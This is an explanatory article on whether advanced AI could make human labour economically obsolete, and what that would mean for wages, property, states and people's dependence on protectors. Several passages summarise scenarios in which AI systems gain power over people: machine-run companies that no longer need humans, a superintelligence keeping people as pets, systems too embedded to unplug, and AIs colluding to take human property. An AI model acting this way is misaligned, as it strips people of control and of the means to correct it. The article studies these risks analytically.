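# Human economic obsolescence and the terms of dependence, protection and obedience

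## What would it mean for people to be economically obsolete and dependent?

Human economic obsolescence means that people can no longer earn a living from their work, because machines do the same work for less than a person needs to live on. Economists, philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers discuss it as a possible result of AI that can do any job a person can. If this happened, most people would depend on someone else for food, housing and safety, and whoever provided these would have no use for their labour. This possibility raises economic questions about whether it could happen and who would provide for people, and moral questions about what a provider could ask for and what people would owe.

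### Obsolescence, unemployment and low wages

The definition compares the price of having a machine do a piece of work with subsistence, the income or resources a person needs to stay alive. Suppose a person needs $20 a day to live, and a machine does a day's bookkeeping for $30. The machine limits what a human bookkeeper can charge, but she can undercut it at $25 and still live on her pay. If the machine's price then falls to $5, no employer has a reason to pay her more than $5 for the same day's work, which leaves her $15 short of subsistence. She can no longer live on bookkeeping, and if machines have also pushed the pay for every other job open to her below subsistence, she is economically obsolete.

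This threshold differs from some better-known ones. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) cites a 2016 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of that happening within 45 years. For people to become economically obsolete, machines need only match the quality of human work, but they must do it at a lower price than the survey's threshold requires. If a machine undercuts a worker at today's wage, she can still accept a lower one. She becomes obsolete only when the wage she would have to accept is too low to keep her alive.

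Economic obsolescence differs from ordinary unemployment. A welder who loses her job in a recession can still do work that someone will pay a living wage for, so it makes sense for her to wait, move or retrain. An obsolete worker would not find such a job by doing any of these. A person can also be obsolete while employed. The bookkeeper who accepts $5 a day has a job, so unemployment statistics would not count her as unemployed.

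Economic obsolescence is also different from a loss of political power. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over where civilization is heading. They count the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain that influence, so temporarily handing decisions to machines would not qualify. People can also keep political power without being economically productive. A pensioner who earns nothing can still vote, sue and join political parties. Some researchers fear that losing economic usefulness would gradually lead to a loss of political influence, which they call gradual disempowerment.

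### Work, property and what others give

Economists studying famines worked out in detail how people come to have enough to eat, long before anyone applied the question to AI. Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, starts by noting that starvation means some people not having enough food, which can happen even when food is plentiful. He argues that some of the worst famines took place with no significant fall in food per head. His best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people. Total supply alone determines little, because what a person eats depends on the food she can obtain by means her society accepts.

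According to Sen, people can obtain goods by selling their labour, trading what they own, producing things with their own resources, or receiving inheritances and transfers. These can be grouped as work, property and what others give. A person's "exchange entitlement" is Sen's term for everything she could get in exchange for what she owns, including her capacity to work. She faces starvation when none of these exchanges would get her enough food.

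In *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, Osmani (1993) describes a fisherman whose boat is sound and whose catch is as large as ever. But the price of fish has fallen so far against the price of rice that his catch no longer buys enough rice to live on. Osmani calls this exchange failure. Economic obsolescence would be an exchange failure of human labour in general. People would be as healthy, skilled and willing to work as before, and the economy might produce far more, but an hour of anybody's work would buy too little to live on.

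Someone who lives on dividends can be economically obsolete without depending on anybody's kindness, and she might do very well if AI made companies richer. But most people can't count on property to protect them. Many own little beyond their ability to work, and ownership depends on other people accepting it. Sen gives the example of a loaf of bread. It is mine because I bought it with money I got by selling an umbrella, which I made from bamboo grown on land my father left me. At each step other people have to keep recognising my claim, and somebody has to enforce it. It is uncertain whether they would do so for owners the economy no longer needed.

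People are economically obsolete and dependent when their work no longer pays and their property is too small or too insecure to live on, so they rely on what others give them. Rich countries already prevent hunger among people without jobs in this way. Writing when unemployment in Britain and America was high, Sen argued that both countries would have had widespread starvation without social security, and that a guaranteed minimum prevented it rather than average wealth.

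### Who might do the protecting

Dependence means needing something important from another party and having few other ways to get it. Everybody needs bread, but a customer with ten bakeries nearby doesn't depend on any one of them. A protector is whoever has the power to keep dependent people safe and supplied. Writers on the subject have mainly considered three possible protectors: a state that taxes AI, a small group of people who own it, and AI systems acting for themselves. Any of them could provide the same amount of food and shelter, but the recipient's position would differ a good deal depending on which one did.

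A person who depended on a state would have a legal claim to support. Osmani treats citizenship of a welfare state as a resource that a person owns, much as a farmer owns land, because it entitles an unemployed citizen to money. If an official refuses her, she can appeal, and if the benefit is too low, she can vote for a party that promises to raise it. But lawmakers can change the law that gives her this claim. Osmani's list of the ways people lose access to food includes transfer failure, in which the benefit itself fails. A government that got its revenue from machines would also have less reason than today's governments to worry about whether its citizens were fit to work.

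Private owners could be just as generous, or more so, but what they gave would be charity. Osmani excludes charity from a person's entitlements because nobody has a legal right to it, whatever one thinks of the moral right. A dependent person could therefore ask for support but not demand it. Her position would depend heavily on how many owners there were, since with several she could turn to another if one refused her. It would improve if the owners gave her shares instead of an allowance. Sen compares a landless labourer with a landless share-cropper. Both have only their labour to offer, but the share-cropper receives part of the crop. When a cyclone ruins some of the harvest, farmers may dismiss some labourers, leaving them with no income, while the share-croppers all carry on with less. A share in what machines produce would give similar protection for as long as the owners or the courts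 honoured it.

AI systems acting for themselves would be the least familiar protector. States and groups of owners consist of people, who have bodies, relatives and some fellow feeling, and who need breathable air. We can't safely assume any of this about an AI system. In the case Critch and Krueger describe, machine-run companies have already replaced human institutions, so people might have no human court or parliament to complain to. People would need these companies to provide supplies and to limit how much they consumed and polluted. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) considers a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people in almost every field. He expects that people would work to please it, as dogs and cats work to please whoever feeds them, and he holds that a pet is unfree even if its owner is kind.

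Real arrangements could mix all three. A state might be legally required to pay benefits out of taxes on two or three companies, whose owners nominally ran their AI systems but left most decisions to them. A citizen's legal right to benefits would be only as secure as the state's power to collect from the companies and the companies' power to direct the systems.

### Protection, obedience and reciprocity

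Protection means keeping someone safe and supplied. A father who feeds his small daughter and holds her hand at the kerb is protecting her.

Obedience, or compliance, means doing what a protector directs because the protector directs it. A teenager obeys his parents if he comes home at ten because they told him to, even though he sees no danger in staying out. If he comes home at ten because he is tired, he isn't obeying them. The difference would matter to anyone whose protector gave good advice, since she might follow it for years before finding out whether she was free to ignore it.

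Reciprocity means returning good for good received, in a fitting amount and when able. For example, a woman whose neighbour drove her to hospital might look after his dog the following month while he is away. She does not owe him something as valuable as a car, and she owes him nothing while she is still in bed. Even if she never recovers enough to walk a dog, she may have the will to give back, which is a sincere readiness to reciprocate whether or not she has the means.

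Protection, obedience and useful help often go together in ordinary life. Children obey the parents who protect them, and many later look after those parents. Economic obsolescence would separate the three, because people would still receive protection but have little of use to give in return. Obedience might then be all they had left that a protector could want.

### Where the worry came from

The English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter written partly as a joke, in the Christchurch newspaper The Press in June 1863. It treats machines as a new kingdom of life that evolves through selection for usefulness to people, as animals evolve through natural selection. Butler predicted that as machines came to regulate themselves, people would become the inferior race and be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected machines to treat people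 well because they would need people to build, feed and repair them, just as people treat their animals kindly because they live off them. This would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and he noted that some machinery was already making machinery. The letter closes by calling for the destruction of every machine.

Nine years later Butler published *Erewhon*, a novel about a country that has done just that. In it he gave the argument to an imaginary author who finds the prospect shameful. This author complains that many people would accept domestication, reasoning that they would probably be better off. He adds that it is already late to withdraw, because steam power has let the population grow so much that giving it up would be like doubling the number of people overnight with no more food.

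The best-known version comes from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The journalist Brad Darrach interviewed him for *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about an early mobile robot. Darrach (1970) reports him as saying that people who lost control to computers might never regain it, and would then live only as long as the computers allowed: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." By Darrach's account, Minsky also expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, while colleagues who thought this hasty predicted 15. These dates were badly wrong, but Darrach's description of dependence has aged better. He pointed out that telephone networks, power grids and food distribution would already break down without computers. He also reported Minsky's answer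 to the suggestion that people could simply unplug a dangerous system. If a country's defence or economy ran on it, Minsky said, unplugging it would be like the country cutting off its own food supply. Butler's machines had a reason to be kind because they needed people, but Minsky's remark leaves kind treatment to luck.

In a 2020 report classifying the ways AI could lead to human extinction, Critch and Krueger describe the economic displacement of humans, which they label a type 2b risk. In their scenario, idealistic founders set up companies that run without people, perhaps to make finance or supply chains more efficient. These companies spread into mining, oil and forestry, and supply one another with raw materials. If some combination of them could sustain and expand an economy with no people in it, humanity would lose its "trade leverage", meaning that it could no longer influence the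 companies by offering or withholding anything they wanted. The companies' resource use and waste would by default endanger human life. People would be safe only if the leading companies coordinated to provide, or at least allow, something like social assistance and environmental protection, for reasons unconnected with what people produced. Critch and Krueger do not say what those reasons might be. They present the scenario as something to guard against and do not forecast that it will happen.

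The first question to settle is whether people could really come to have nothing to sell, since people who can still earn a living need a protector much less. The second is why a government or a stronger AI might protect people it does not need, because its reasons affect what it would ask in return. The questions after that are whether people would owe their protector obedience, what justice and gratitude require when one side has nothing to give, whether people could be free on such terms, and what a person is worth if nobody needs them.

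## Could people come to have nothing that AI systems would pay for?

Whether people would need a protector depends first on what their work could earn and then on what they own. Economists start from the same principle but disagree about whether AI would push wages below subsistence.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

The party with the comparative advantage in a task is the one that gives up the least other work to do it, even if another party does every task better. Suppose a machine can write either 100 letters or 20 contracts in a day, and a woman can write either ten letters or one contract. The machine is better at both, but it gives up a fifth of a contract for each letter it writes, while she gives up only a tenth. She therefore has the comparative advantage in letters, and an employer who gives her the letters frees the machine to write more contracts.

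Her earnings depend on the cost of the machine's time. If the machine rents for $20 a day, its letters cost 20 cents each, so nobody will pay her more than that for one of hers. A day spent writing ten letters earns her $2, while a day spent on a contract would earn her only $1. If food and shelter cost $10 a day, she can't live on what she earns from letters, even though they are the work in which she has a comparative advantage.

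Now suppose computing is so scarce that the same machine rents for $2,000 a day. A machine-written letter then costs $20, and she can earn up to $200 a day if customers still want letters at that price, even though neither she nor the machine has become better or worse at writing. Comparative advantage gives her the same job in both cases. It guarantees that she earns something, because hiring her always saves some computing, but not that she can live on the pay. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that the principle also doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or who will receive the gains.

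### Will computing stay scarce?

The economics blogger Noah Smith has made the best-known hopeful argument. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he wrote in 2024 and reposted with clarifications two years later, he supposes that AI becomes better than people at everything. In an hour of medical work, an AI could produce $1,000 of value and a human doctor $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 if it were used for electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so the human doctor keeps her job even though the AI is five times as productive at it.

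This works because computing is limited and people don't run on it. Smith compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs one because his own time is limited. Some readers replied that computing would become too cheap for the limit to matter. Smith answers that a society with that much AI would be very rich and would keep finding valuable new uses for it, so using it for a low-value job would always mean giving up a more valuable use.

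Matthew Barnett accepts comparative advantage but thinks wages could still be too low to buy food. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human workers in every task. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

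His argument uses a standard formula for an economy's output, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals what one more worker would add to output. AGI would act like an enormous increase in labour. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. If labour grows a hundredfold and capital doesn't grow, the wage falls by 84%. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage returns to where it started. But production also needs land, and investment can't create much more of it. If land has an exponent of 0.1 and capital's exponent drops to 0.3, the wage falls by 37% even when labour and capital both grow a hundredfold.

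Better technology could outweigh this, and Barnett thinks it might do so for many years after AGI arrives, but he doesn't expect it to do so forever. Productivity growth of only 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, scarce land and energy would push wages down. In an economy of people alone, wages can't stay below subsistence, because workers die and the survivors' labor becomes more valuable. AI workers would remove this floor, since they could keep working for less than it costs to feed a person.

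Smith and Barnett agree that people would be in trouble if they had to compete with AI for land and energy. In his repost, Smith calls for a legal limit on how much land and energy data centres can use. They differ over how long computing will be the scarcer resource. Smith points to the cost of a chip factory, which doubles every four years by one rule of thumb, while energy prices have changed little. He infers that something other than energy is holding back the supply of computing. Barnett thinks computing is one of the easier things to expand, because the world's supply doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous undertaking.

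Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading model at once, or billions of copies of more efficient open models. Billions of people work, so copies of the best AI would still be scarce by comparison, which supports Smith. But the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, work that uses $200 of computing today would cost less than $10 in about 14 months. These benchmarks don't measure performance in actual jobs, and prices can't keep falling this fast indefinitely. Even so, Smith's answer about cheap computing is incomplete, because it addresses the price of each unit of computing but not the number of units a job needs. Better software reduces that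 number, which lowers the highest wage a worker could earn for the job.

### Restrepo's model of the long run

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages if AI software and the supply of computing kept improving. He assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work, including physical and social work, with a finite amount of computing, and that the total amount of computing grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, can stay the same size while everything else grows. Under these assumptions, computers in the long run do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves.

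In this model a worker can earn at most the value of the computing needed to replace her (the letter writer's $2 or $200), because above that an employer would save money by using computers instead. If computers do the same work, she earns exactly that amount. If her work is supplementary and computers don't do it, she earns less.

Total output becomes the sum of what computers add and what people add. The human part stays roughly fixed while computing grows, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹, equivalent to at most 100,000 brains. But he also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second. Ten billion people would then supply at most about one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

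Restrepo nevertheless concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to, they would produce what they earned in the old economy. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, moving them would increase total output. But output can't be increased in an economy that already uses its resources as well as it can, so their wages there must be at least as high as the old ones.

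This is consistent with the example of the letter writer on $2 a day, because making things in Restrepo's economy takes only labour and computing. Cheap computing would therefore lower the price of food as well as her wage, and the $10 she needs to live on would fall too. Her wage can drop below subsistence only if something else keeps food and shelter expensive.

Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other resources are scarce, since the zone without AI would need fields that AI companies also wanted. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of energy and land, and that even if it didn't, wages and land rents together would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor." That is true of a population as a whole, but a tenant who owns no land would lose wages and gain no rent.

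Wages could also rise for years before they fell. In his talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek describes wages rising until automation reaches some threshold, then suddenly collapsing. While machines can do most tasks but not all, the tasks left to people limit total output, so employers pay well for them. Restrepo finds a similar drop for individual workers when software is the limit on automation. A worker's pay falls abruptly when computers become able to do the last task that only people with her skill could do.

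People might keep some of those tasks if robots remain expensive. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's model so that physical tasks cost more to automate than mental ones. Labour can then keep a positive share of income even if computing power grows without limit. That would help people who can do physical work, as long as robots cost more than they do.

### Horses

People who worry about wages often mention horses. After the motor car arrived, horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed. Smith explains that horse feed was getting cheaper, but a horse also needed stable space in town and hours of human care, and people could make more money by using the land and time for something else. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer of them.

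Horses could work as well as ever after cars arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. The same could happen to human wages, though horses are a poor guide to everything else. A horse's earnings went to its owner, who decided whether to feed it. Horses held no shares in car companies, so they gained nothing from the wealth that cars created, and they couldn't vote for a tax on cars or a law protecting pasture. People can own shares and vote, and Smith expects most governments to step in before AI's demand for energy causes anyone to starve.

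Being human hasn't always been enough to protect people, however. Smith's example is a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. Farming for distant buyers may have made it worse. The people who starved had little property and, under British rule, no vote that could have changed the policy.

### Work that people want from other people

Some jobs might escape Restrepo's wage ceiling because customers want a human to do them. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses the "relational sector" as something that may stay scarce. In this sector, customers pay partly for contact with another person, as with a nanny or a stage actor.

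Restrepo doubts that many customers would insist on a human if the alternative were good enough. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He also asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from an AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. His argument is convincing for medicine, where the patient mainly wants to get well, but less so for a tennis final or an evening with a friend, where the customer wants to watch or be with a person.

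Even when customers prefer a human, they need money to pay one. If a town of 10,000 people owned nothing and bought its food from automated farms, the residents could cut one another's hair and teach one another's children, but that would bring in no money for food. If each of them needed $10 worth of food and other machine-made goods a day, the town would have to sell outsiders $100,000 worth of haircuts, concerts and company a day. Five hundred rich customers spending $200 each could support it. For humanity as a whole, the outsiders would be the owners of the machines, or AI systems with incomes of their own. The owners would have to buy a great deal of human company, and AI systems might not buy any.

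### Where things stood in late 2026

AI can't yet do all human work, but the range of work it can finish without help has grown quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Professionals had already completed each project, usually for a paying client. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

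The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for that model's successor in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

This doesn't mean AI can do 41% of all jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and projects that required dealing with other people, and an employee does more than complete well-defined projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

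The price of the AI matters as well as its success rate. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that the mid-2026 tests capped spending per project at $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. Spread over 11.5 hours, $150 comes to about $13 an hour. A freelancer could match that price and still live on her earnings in most of the world. If the price fell thirteenfold in a year, as it has on Epoch's benchmarks, she would have to work for about $1 an hour to compete.

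AI has so far made Anthropic's employees more productive. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Employees produced more code and closed more sales, and the company ran short of human attention. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. This resembles the early stage that Korinek describes, in which machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. But junior technical jobs also made up a smaller share of the company's hiring, and a firm that builds AI is not typical.

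Payroll records show a similar split between younger and older workers in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no sign that AI was displacing workers across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate. This was mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Base pay changed little.

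Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used. Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. In October 2026, the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations, although total employment in them had not discernibly fallen. In November, a Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

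These studies describe a labour market in which some young people find it harder to start a career. Economic obsolescence would be much broader, with pay falling in almost every job a person could do.

### Living on property

If work stopped paying, people could still live on rents, dividends and savings, as retired people already do. The economist Robin Hanson made the comparison with retirement in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009). He argued that someone choosing a country to retire to would care much more about whether its people respected her property than whether they valued her skills or shared her opinions. In the same way, people living among far more capable robots should mainly want the robots to obey a law that protects human property too. In an economy made rich by such robots, even a modest income might buy a comfortable life.

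Such people would be much weaker than the machines, but people don't usually lose their property just because they are weak. Any individual is already far weaker than the rest of society, yet her neighbours don't take her house, because they rely on the same laws that protect her. It is less clear that AI systems would rely on laws that protected people. People might instead be like chimpanzees, which have no way to hold human beings to an agreement about their forests.

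Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, proposes letting AI systems own property so that they would have something to lose. He argues that the other 49 American states could seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, but don't because everyone else would then wonder whose property was next. AI systems that owned property might leave human owners alone for the same reason. He acknowledges that the argument fails if a single AI becomes powerful enough to ignore everyone else, or if AI systems can agree to rob only humans.

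David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, is less confident that ownership would last. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he describes a future in which a small number of people own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, without producing anything in it or understanding how it works. He compares them to a king who once owned everything and is now a figurehead. He doesn't claim to know how they would lose their property, and he accepts that they might keep collecting a small rent forever.

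In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge says he thinks human owners would lose ground even if nobody broke the law. His example is the landed aristocracy, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution but became minor players within 100 to 200 years. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and most of the growth went to new companies. An aristocrat who wanted a share in all of these companies would have had trouble finding them and buying in, as an ordinary investor would with technology start-ups today.

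Millidge adds that owners have to capture all new wealth to keep their share of the total. If AI systems arrive as new owners and get 1% of the new wealth in each round of growth, the original owners' share halves after about 69 rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners usually capture less than half of new wealth. Even if they captured exactly half, they would have less than 1% of the total after seven rounds. They might also lose control well before that, because managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do.

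A smaller share of a larger economy can still be a good income. If the economy grew a thousandfold while the original owners' share fell from 100% to 1%, they would be ten times richer. Millidge expects most people to live much better during this period than they do now, so his argument is mainly about power. Some members of a class can also prosper while the class as a whole declines. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* objects that the aristocracy was never a single class with one interest, and that a landowner who bought railway shares early could do well while others declined.

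Growing richer wouldn't help people buy something they needed if its supply were fixed and richer buyers wanted it too. Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* gives the example of houses with sea views. Duvenaud thinks the same could happen with the land and electricity people need to live. He expects a long and comfortable period first, while the machine economy grows and people enjoy cheap goods. Suppose that during this period a family's dividends start at $50,000 a year and rise by 5% annually. Its food and rent start at $10,000 a year but rise by 10% annually, because machine-run companies want the same land and power. After about 35 years, the dividends no longer cover food and rent.

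A family that owned its house and fields would be safer, since nobody can outbid an owner who refuses to sell. To get the land, someone would have to tax the family off it, change the law or use force. Duvenaud suggests this might happen if a government, or the rest of the economy, came to regard it as "criminally decadent" for a few people to occupy an acre that could support millions of virtual minds.

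### Who owns enough?

Many people have too little property to rely on, even in a rich country. Trammell reports in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In 2022, 42% held no shares, so dividends could reach at most 58%, and many of those own very little.

At $10 a day, subsistence costs $3,650 a year. If shares pay out 2% of their value annually, a person needs $182,500 in shares to live on the income. If automation raised the payout tenfold and the cost of living stayed the same, $18,250 would be enough. More Americans own $18,250 in shares than own $182,500, but the 42% who own no shares would still receive nothing.

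A house would still give its owner shelter, but it might not bring in much money. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell expects automation to add little to the value of a cheap house, since it isn't used to make chips, robots or energy. Much of the gain from automation may go to young AI companies that small investors can't buy into because the shares aren't publicly traded.

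People in poor countries would be in an even worse position. Their countries have been catching up by importing machinery and combining it with cheap labour. Trammell argues that if machines could replace that labour, average incomes would depend largely on how much capital each country already had, although some countries might do well from natural resources.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are far more optimistic about most people's prospects. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They expect even small holdings to pay for a comfortable retirement, but concede that people who owned almost nothing before full automation might live dreary lives or even starve. They consider this risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies, because they expect governments there to keep paying for those who can't support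 themselves.

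## Would governments go on protecting citizens whose work they do not need?

Rich democracies already support citizens without jobs, but they raise much of the money by taxing workers. Whether they would continue if hardly anyone earned enough from work to tax depends on why they provide that support now.

### What states need from people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they can't function without them. A government needs workers to produce the wealth it taxes, officials to carry out its decisions, and soldiers and police to keep it in power. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, the paper traces many public benefits to these needs. States built schools to get skilled workers, and the need for large, motivated armies gave them a reason to extend political rights to the people who served. Even a dictator needs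 people to staff the secret police and has to avoid provoking a coup.

AI could weaken all of these reasons. If AI systems produced most of a country's output, most tax revenue would come from the profits they generated, and a government would gain little by keeping its citizens healthy and educated. At present a government can't treat its population too badly, because its soldiers come from that population and might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines did the work of soldiers and police, a government would lose both restraints, and AI surveillance might let it break up a protest before the protest grew.

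Kulveit and colleagues expect this gradual disempowerment to affect the economy and culture as well as the state, without any AI system seizing power or anyone having to plan it. Governments would adopt AI because it was cheaper than human officials and rival states were adopting it. Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. People might live well under such a government, but they would have less power to stop it if it began to neglect them.

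Redistribution would keep people fed but also make them more dependent on the state. Suppose a woman pays $12,000 a year in tax and uses $9,000 worth of public services. Her government is $3,000 a year better off for having her. If AI takes her job and the government pays her $15,000 a year out of a tax on AI companies, she costs it $24,000 a year and brings in nothing. She has lost the economic leverage she had over the state and now relies on it for her income, which gives it leverage over her.

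### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument in harsher terms. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. Silicon Valley companies, for example, did their programmers' laundry because rivals would otherwise have hired the programmers away. Drago and Laine expect states and companies to lose their incentive to invest in people when AI does the work instead, which they call the "intelligence curse". Parents might still prefer a human teacher, but a government with no need for educated workers would have less reason to fund the school.

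The name "intelligence curse" refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be poorer and worse governed than their resources would suggest. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and its army, and it has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. AI could staff the ministries and the army, and it wouldn't run out.

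Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies grew to provide as large a share as oil does in those countries, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

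### Fewer people in charge

A government might need fewer people to run it long before AI could do every job. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) divides workers by whether they could work from home during the Covid-19 pandemic. "Networkers" could, because they received information over the internet, applied their knowledge to it and sent out more. "Caretakers" had to be physically present. Networkers include many of the people who guide decisions in large organisations, and their jobs are the easiest for AI to learn from recorded examples.

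Nineteenth-century inventions had the opposite effect. Motors replaced muscle, while the telegraph and its successors made it useful to employ many more people to process information. Myerson thinks the large, literate middle class that resulted may have helped democracy to spread. AI could send people back to caretaking jobs and leave fewer people directing larger organisations. A country might then have plenty of work for nurses and electricians but much less for the officials who know how its government operates and can obstruct it.

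Leaders who depend on human officials have a reason to keep their word. In *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024), Myerson argues that a large state needs agents who expect national leaders to reward them for putting the state above their local connections. A leader who cheated such agents would soon have trouble finding others. AI administrators could do the same work without expecting a reward, so a leader who relied on them would need the trust of fewer people.

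### States that live on oil

The closest existing test of the argument is the "rentier state", which gets most of its money from sources such as oil instead of from taxing its people's work. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed a field that had produced hundreds of studies since 2001. He concluded that oil tends to keep authoritarian governments in power longer, increases some kinds of corruption and helps set off violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries.

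Researchers still disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Some have compared oil states with their own earlier histories and found no consistent effect. Others reply that the effect appeared only in the 1970s, when many governments took over profits that foreign oil companies had been keeping. The effect also seems to depend on how democratic a country was before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

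Oil states also treat their people very differently. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who ruled them throughout that period took power. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty while the president's circle kept the oil money.

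The contrast counts against simple versions of the resource curse. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their rulers don't depend on them. Oman's record on child deaths is hard to reconcile with that claim.

Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to the threats its rulers faced. They studied the country in the 1960s and 1970s, when the sultan was fighting a left-wing rebellion, and then tested their explanation on countries around the world. They used synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened in a threatened state without the threat by combining the records of similar unthreatened states, and difference-in-differences, which compares how welfare changed over time in threatened and unthreatened states. They conclude that when a movement threatens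 to overthrow the whole political order, oil rulers provide welfare on a large scale in the hope of winning the population over. Without such a threat, they expect rulers to share the oil money with a small group of supporters.

The generous Gulf monarchies give their citizens public jobs, subsidies and services largely in exchange for political quiet, and citizens have little say over who governs. These benefits depend little on who does the work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of it, yet the state gives far more to its citizens. This is encouraging for people who expect to become economically obsolete, since it means a state can support people well without needing their labour. But Gulf citizens are few and cheap to support relative to oil income, and rulers have had reasons to want their loyalty. Several of these governments have also introduced taxes and cut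 subsidies in recent years.

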